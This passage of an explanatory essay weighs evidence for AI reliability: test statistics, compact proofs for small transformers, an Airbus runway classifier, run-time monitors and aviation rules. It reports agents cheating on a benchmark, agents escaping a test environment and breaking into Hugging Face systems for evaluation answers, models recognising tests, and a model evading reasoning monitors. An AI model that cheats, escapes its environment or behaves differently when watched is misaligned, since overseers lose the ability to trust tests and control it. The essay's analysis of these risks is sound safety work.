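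The figures for Claude and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The report also describes a case outside the benchmark, in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

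Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, with each variant of a scenario run five times. Repeated runs show how consistently a model behaves in one situation, but little about how it behaves in situations outside the set. Even if a model never cheated in 25 randomly chosen scenarios, that would only support the claim that it cheats in fewer than about 11% of such scenarios (3/n gives a slightly high limit for so few tests). The scenarios are also not a random sample of what users ask for, because Gray Swan's researchers wrote them.

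The rates are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting how often a model will cheat in ordinary work. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the difference between 0.8% and 1.1%. Even a low rate matters over many tasks. If the 0.8% rate held in ordinary work, an agent would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks.

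### Models that recognise tests

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but a model can still recognise an unfamiliar task as a test. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did this, and later models have done so too.

GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in the table. It also shows more signs of recognizing when it is being tested than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reproduces the card's highlights and adds that similar scores on alignment tests may even mean that developers are losing ground, since he expects the tests to become more misleading over time.

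A model's ability to recognise tests can severely weaken the statistical evidence. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises half of 5,000 tests. Only the other 2,500 provide evidence about its behaviour in use, so a run with no failures supports an upper limit of 0.12% on its failure rate. If it recognises every test, the run supports no limit.

Developers don't know what share of tests a model recognises. Counting how often its written reasoning mentions a test gives only a minimum. The news site Transformer points out that GPT-6 Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models, so the true rate may be higher than the count. Apollo Research, which had early access to that model, concluded that its low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

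That statement is about the tests, and the model may behave just as well in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as updated six days after publication, similarly states that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Developers can look for better evidence by drawing test tasks from real use, or by weakening the features that respond to tests and checking whether misbehaviour increases. This problem does not arise with an ordinary image classifier, which cannot treat a test photograph differently because someone is grading the answer.

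### From a failure rate to a domain without failures

For the example network, an explanation can provide a guarantee even when the failure rate is high. If "clear" is always correct, the network fails wherever x2 is at least 0.55 and x1 + x2 is at least 1.1. This region covers 30.4% of possible inputs, so 5,000 inputs drawn uniformly would include about 1,500 failures.

Anyone who saw only that rate would reject the network. But the failures have a simple cause. The second hidden node lowers the output and the first raises it, and the difference between the sums entering them is

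(x1 + x2 − 1) − (x1 − x2) = 2x2 − 1

The x1 terms cancel when the sum entering the first node is subtracted from the sum entering the second. If x2 is below 0.55, the second sum exceeds the first by less than 0.1. A ReLU never widens the gap between two numbers, so the second node's output also exceeds the first's by less than 0.1. The constant of 0.1 therefore keeps y above zero.

This both proves and explains the rule "x2 < 0.55 implies clear". Testing the same range on a grid with steps of 0.01 would take 5,555 runs and leave the values between grid points untested.

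The developer can use the rule to set the operational design domain, the conditions in which people are meant and allowed to use a system. If the domain is x2 < 0.55, the network makes no errors in it, regardless of how the inputs are distributed there. The 3/n limit, by contrast, no longer holds if the distribution changes.

The domain covers 55% of all inputs, but the network is right on 69.6%, so the restriction excludes 14.6% of all inputs that the network would have handled correctly. A wider domain, "x2 < 0.55 or x1 + x2 < 1.1", includes all of them but requires a slightly longer rule. For a network that processes road scenes, the boundary between inputs it handles correctly and inputs it doesn't would rarely be this easy to write down.

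### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried the same thing on networks trained from data. They asked whether understanding how a network works can reduce the computation needed to prove its accuracy.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each starting from different random weights, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences, which is few enough to test them all. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of them.

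The team then worked out how the networks do it. An attention layer takes a weighted average of information from the four positions. In these networks, the weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number. In the sequence 12, 40, 41, 7, the number 41 gets about 77% of the weight and 40 gets nearly all the rest. The network then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, so 41 gets the highest score. With three 40s and one 41, the share of 41 drops to 53%, and small contributions from other parts of the network are more likely to change the answer.

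This explanation allows proofs of different lengths, which Gross and colleagues measured by the number of arithmetic operations:

1. The longest proof runs every sequence. It needs no understanding of the network.
2. A much shorter one uses the fact that attention takes an average. For 5, 20, 50, 9, it is enough to check related sequences that keep the largest number (50) and the last number (9) and have at most one other number, such as 5, 5, 50, 9 and 20, 20, 50, 9. If the network is right on all of these, it must be right on the mixture. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations of three numbers to check.
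3. The shortest proofs go through pairs of numbers and assume the worst about the third. They also use the finding that the weight depends almost entirely on the size of the number that receives it, so a short list of values can stand in for a large table.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
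| Pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Pairs, with the most simplified calculation | 2 million | 28.3% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points, but shortening the proof by another factor of 16 loses 25 more. The networks are equally accurate in every row, but the shorter proofs establish less about them.

Part of the loss arises because a proof that finds the worst case of two quantities separately may set a number they share to two different values. The same error spoiled the interval bound on the example network. Gross and colleagues reduced it by moving the average effect of the shared number from one quantity to the other before taking the minimums. Without that step, the 70.2% in the table drops to 34.9%.

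A compact proof can also be used to test an explanation. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be tighter when the simplified description of attention fitted the network more closely. An explanation that only sounds right will not produce a tight guarantee. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because such proofs take into account many of the qualities of a good explanation.

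The main obstacle is the part of the network that nobody understands. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small contributions, each either 0.1 or −0.1 at random. Their sum typically has a size of about 1, but a proof has to allow for 10. When the team simplified each matrix behind the attention weights separately, the worst-case error became orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel, and suggest settling for estimates of the typical case, which would no longer be guarantees.

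*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to networks trained on another small task, the operations of mathematical groups, for which two research teams had proposed contradictory mechanisms. The paper's explanation led to a proof that ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee.

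Ordinary tests support a higher minimum accuracy for the transformers than any of the short proofs. A random sample of 5,000 sequences would contain about four errors, which supports an accuracy of at least 99.8% with 95% confidence. Both the sample and the proofs assume that all sequences are equally likely. The networks also have only one layer and lack several standard parts of a language model. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights. So far, researchers can use compact proofs to check explanations of very small networks, but not yet to certify a deployed language model.

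### A runway classifier

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks this claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. A prototype from Airbus shows what some of this evidence looks like for a camera system, and how much more the case would need.

Airbus collected video on 400 flights over two years for a project on autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing that ended in 2020. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) examines a network trained on images from this footage. The network has about 8,000 ReLU nodes and labels 32 × 32 pixel greyscale images as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or no object. Such a system could warn pilots, who must watch the tarmac while managing the aircraft and the flight plan.

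The network labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly, or 85.3%. The team then used the verifier Marabou to check whether three kinds of change could alter the correct answers:

- Noise moves every pixel separately, by up to a set amount.
- Brightness adds the same number to every pixel.
- Contrast multiplies each pixel's distance from an average grey by the same factor.

Marabou accepts only ranges for the inputs, so the team added a layer in front of the network. To model brightness, this layer has one extra node whose value it adds to all 1,024 pixels. The verifier then needs only a range for that node.

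The team wanted results for 30 combinations of noise and brightness and nine levels of contrast per image. They deduced about 60% of these without running the verifier. If the answer stays the same under a brightness change of up to 0.3, it also stays the same under one of up to 0.2, and if noise of 0.05 can change the answer, so can noise of 0.1. Even so, a single query could run for up to 6.25 hours before they stopped it, and the noise and brightness analysis timed out on 48 images.

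The network was much more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. Elboher and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because engineers can reduce camera noise, while weather and time of day are hard to predict. But the difference between noise and brightness follows partly from how the two are defined. Adding 0.1 to every pixel is one of the many changes that noise of 0.1 allows, so a brightness change can never do more damage than noise of the same size.

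Airbus does not intend to use this network in real life and is developing more robust ones. These are the gaps that an assurance case for such a system would have to close:

| Claim | Evidence in the study | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| The system recognises what it meets on the ground | 85.3% accuracy on test images | Far fewer errors, measured on new flights |
| Changes in light do not alter a correct answer | Proofs and counterexamples for brightness and contrast | Fog, glare, rain and shadows |
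| The network responds to the object itself | None | Attribution, followed by tests with changed backgrounds |
| The system detects conditions it cannot handle | None | A monitor and a fallback |

New flights matter more than new images here. If images from the same flight tend to fail together, even a perfect score on images from all 400 flights would only support the claim that the failure rate is below 0.75% per flight.

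The explanations in the third row guard against shortcuts like the source tags in the horse photographs. If vehicles in the recordings always appeared near a painted line, the network might recognise the line instead of the vehicle, and it could still be proved that brightness does not change the network's answer.

### Monitoring in operation

A run-time monitor checks that the conditions the evidence depends on still hold while the system is operating. For the example network, the monitor makes a single comparison and, if x2 is 0.55 or more, withholds the network's answer and passes the decision to a person or a simpler program. The monitor reads the same number as the network, so the proof applies exactly, but the monitor cannot detect whether a broken sensor supplied that number.

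The Airbus proofs are harder to turn into a monitor. Each one covers a set of changes to a particular test image, and a new runway picture will almost never fall within any of those sets. Engineers also can't run the verifier on every new picture, because a query can take hours. They have to rely on rougher checks, such as whether the overall brightness is within the range of the training data, and these can miss unusual pictures.

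The misses belong in the calculation. Suppose that 2% of inputs fall outside the domain, that the monitor catches 95% of them, and that the network gets half of the rest wrong:

1. Undetected inputs outside the domain cause errors on 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.05% of all inputs.
2. Inside the domain, 5,000 clean tests limit the failure rate to 0.06%, which adds up to 0.059% of all inputs.
3. The total is about 0.11%, and the monitor accounts for nearly half of it.

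The monitor's catch rate also needs evidence. To show that it misses fewer than 5% of unusual inputs, the developer needs to test it on about 60 such inputs without a miss, and they must resemble the unusual inputs that will occur in use. Such inputs are hard to collect because nobody expects them. The limits on the network and the monitor each have 95% confidence, so the chance that at least one of them is wrong can be as high as 10%.

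ACAS Xu allows a stronger design because there is a table to use where the networks are wrong. A developer could round the inputs to the table's grid, compare the networks with the table in all 120 million states, and store a correction wherever they disagree. If they disagreed in 10% of states, there would be 12 million corrections. Each fits into four bytes, with 27 bits for the state and three for the advisory, so the list would take up 48 megabytes, well within the 512 megabytes of a current flight computer. The system would then issue the table's best advisory in every grid state, but it would also inherit any faults in the table.

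For language models, the monitor is often another model that reads an agent's reasoning and actions. The monitor works less well if the agent can adapt to it. The highlights Mowshowitz reproduces include a finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitors of its reasoning better than its predecessor in some tests. He still expects monitors that see both reasoning and actions to catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, for now. If a model hides its reasoning on the same occasions that it misbehaves, multiplying the model's and the monitor's failure rates as if they were independent would make the system look much safer than it is.

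### What aviation rules ask for

Regulators want several kinds of evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second edition of its machine learning guidance in March 2024. One part of its approach, learning assurance, adapts the usual controls on software development to systems that learn from data. Developers must define the operational design domain, show that their data represent it, and show that the trained model performs well on new data and remains stable under disturbances.

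The guidance treats explainability separately and distinguishes two audiences. Engineers and accident investigators need to understand how the model behaves and why it failed. Pilots and controllers need information they can use when making a decision, which may be only a signal that the system's output is uncertain. EASA anticipates that developers will not always be able to understand a network's inner workings well enough. In that case, it expects them to reduce the remaining risk by other means, such as supervising the network's output.

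In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in aviation, which would turn this approach into detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

### Is tested performance enough?

Some people argue that a good record in tests is enough evidence for a user. Alex John London made this argument about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, because experience had shown that it worked. London warns that insisting on an explanation can lead hospitals to reject the more accurate of two systems.

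Kwiatkowska and Zhang's *When to Trust AI* sets a higher standard for high-stakes uses, requiring provable guarantees for a system's critical autonomous decisions. In one of their examples, changing a single pixel in a road image changes a network's classification of a traffic light from red to green. They also argue that users benefit from explanations, and note that people tend to trust automation too much. They recommend proofs only where safety or security is critical, because proofs take so much computation.

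A verifier may prove a property of an ACAS Xu network by splitting the problem into thousands of cases, without explaining why the property holds. The proof is enough if the specification covers everything that matters. An explanation is useful for inputs that neither the tests nor the specification cover. In the example network, passing 5,000 tests below x2 = 0.55 gives no information about x2 = 0.6, but the formula 2x2 − 1 shows where failures begin.

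The comparison with aspirin is valid where the assumptions behind the 3/n limit hold. A drug stays the same after its trial and cannot behave differently because it is being tested. Later patients may differ from those in the trial, but doctors usually notice side effects and can stop the treatment. A spam filter is similar. Its errors do little harm and are easy to see, and about 3,000 tests without a failure are enough to support a tolerable failure rate of one in a thousand. An explanation of why the filter works would be useful, but the decision to use it does not depend on having one.

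Tests cannot show that a collision-avoidance system meets the required failure rates, so the case that it works has to rest partly on proofs or on an understanding of how it fails. But a bad explanation can be worse than none. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, some participants still recommended a faulty dog-breed classifier after seeing its heatmaps. An explanation should therefore count as evidence only if it has correctly predicted failures or supported a proof.

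Agents built on large language models are the hardest case because they may recognise when they are being tested, and neither proofs nor complete explanations exist for networks of their size. Developers who need a guarantee can still get one from the ordinary software around the model. For example, an agent without permission to delete another team's files cannot delete them, however often it cheats.
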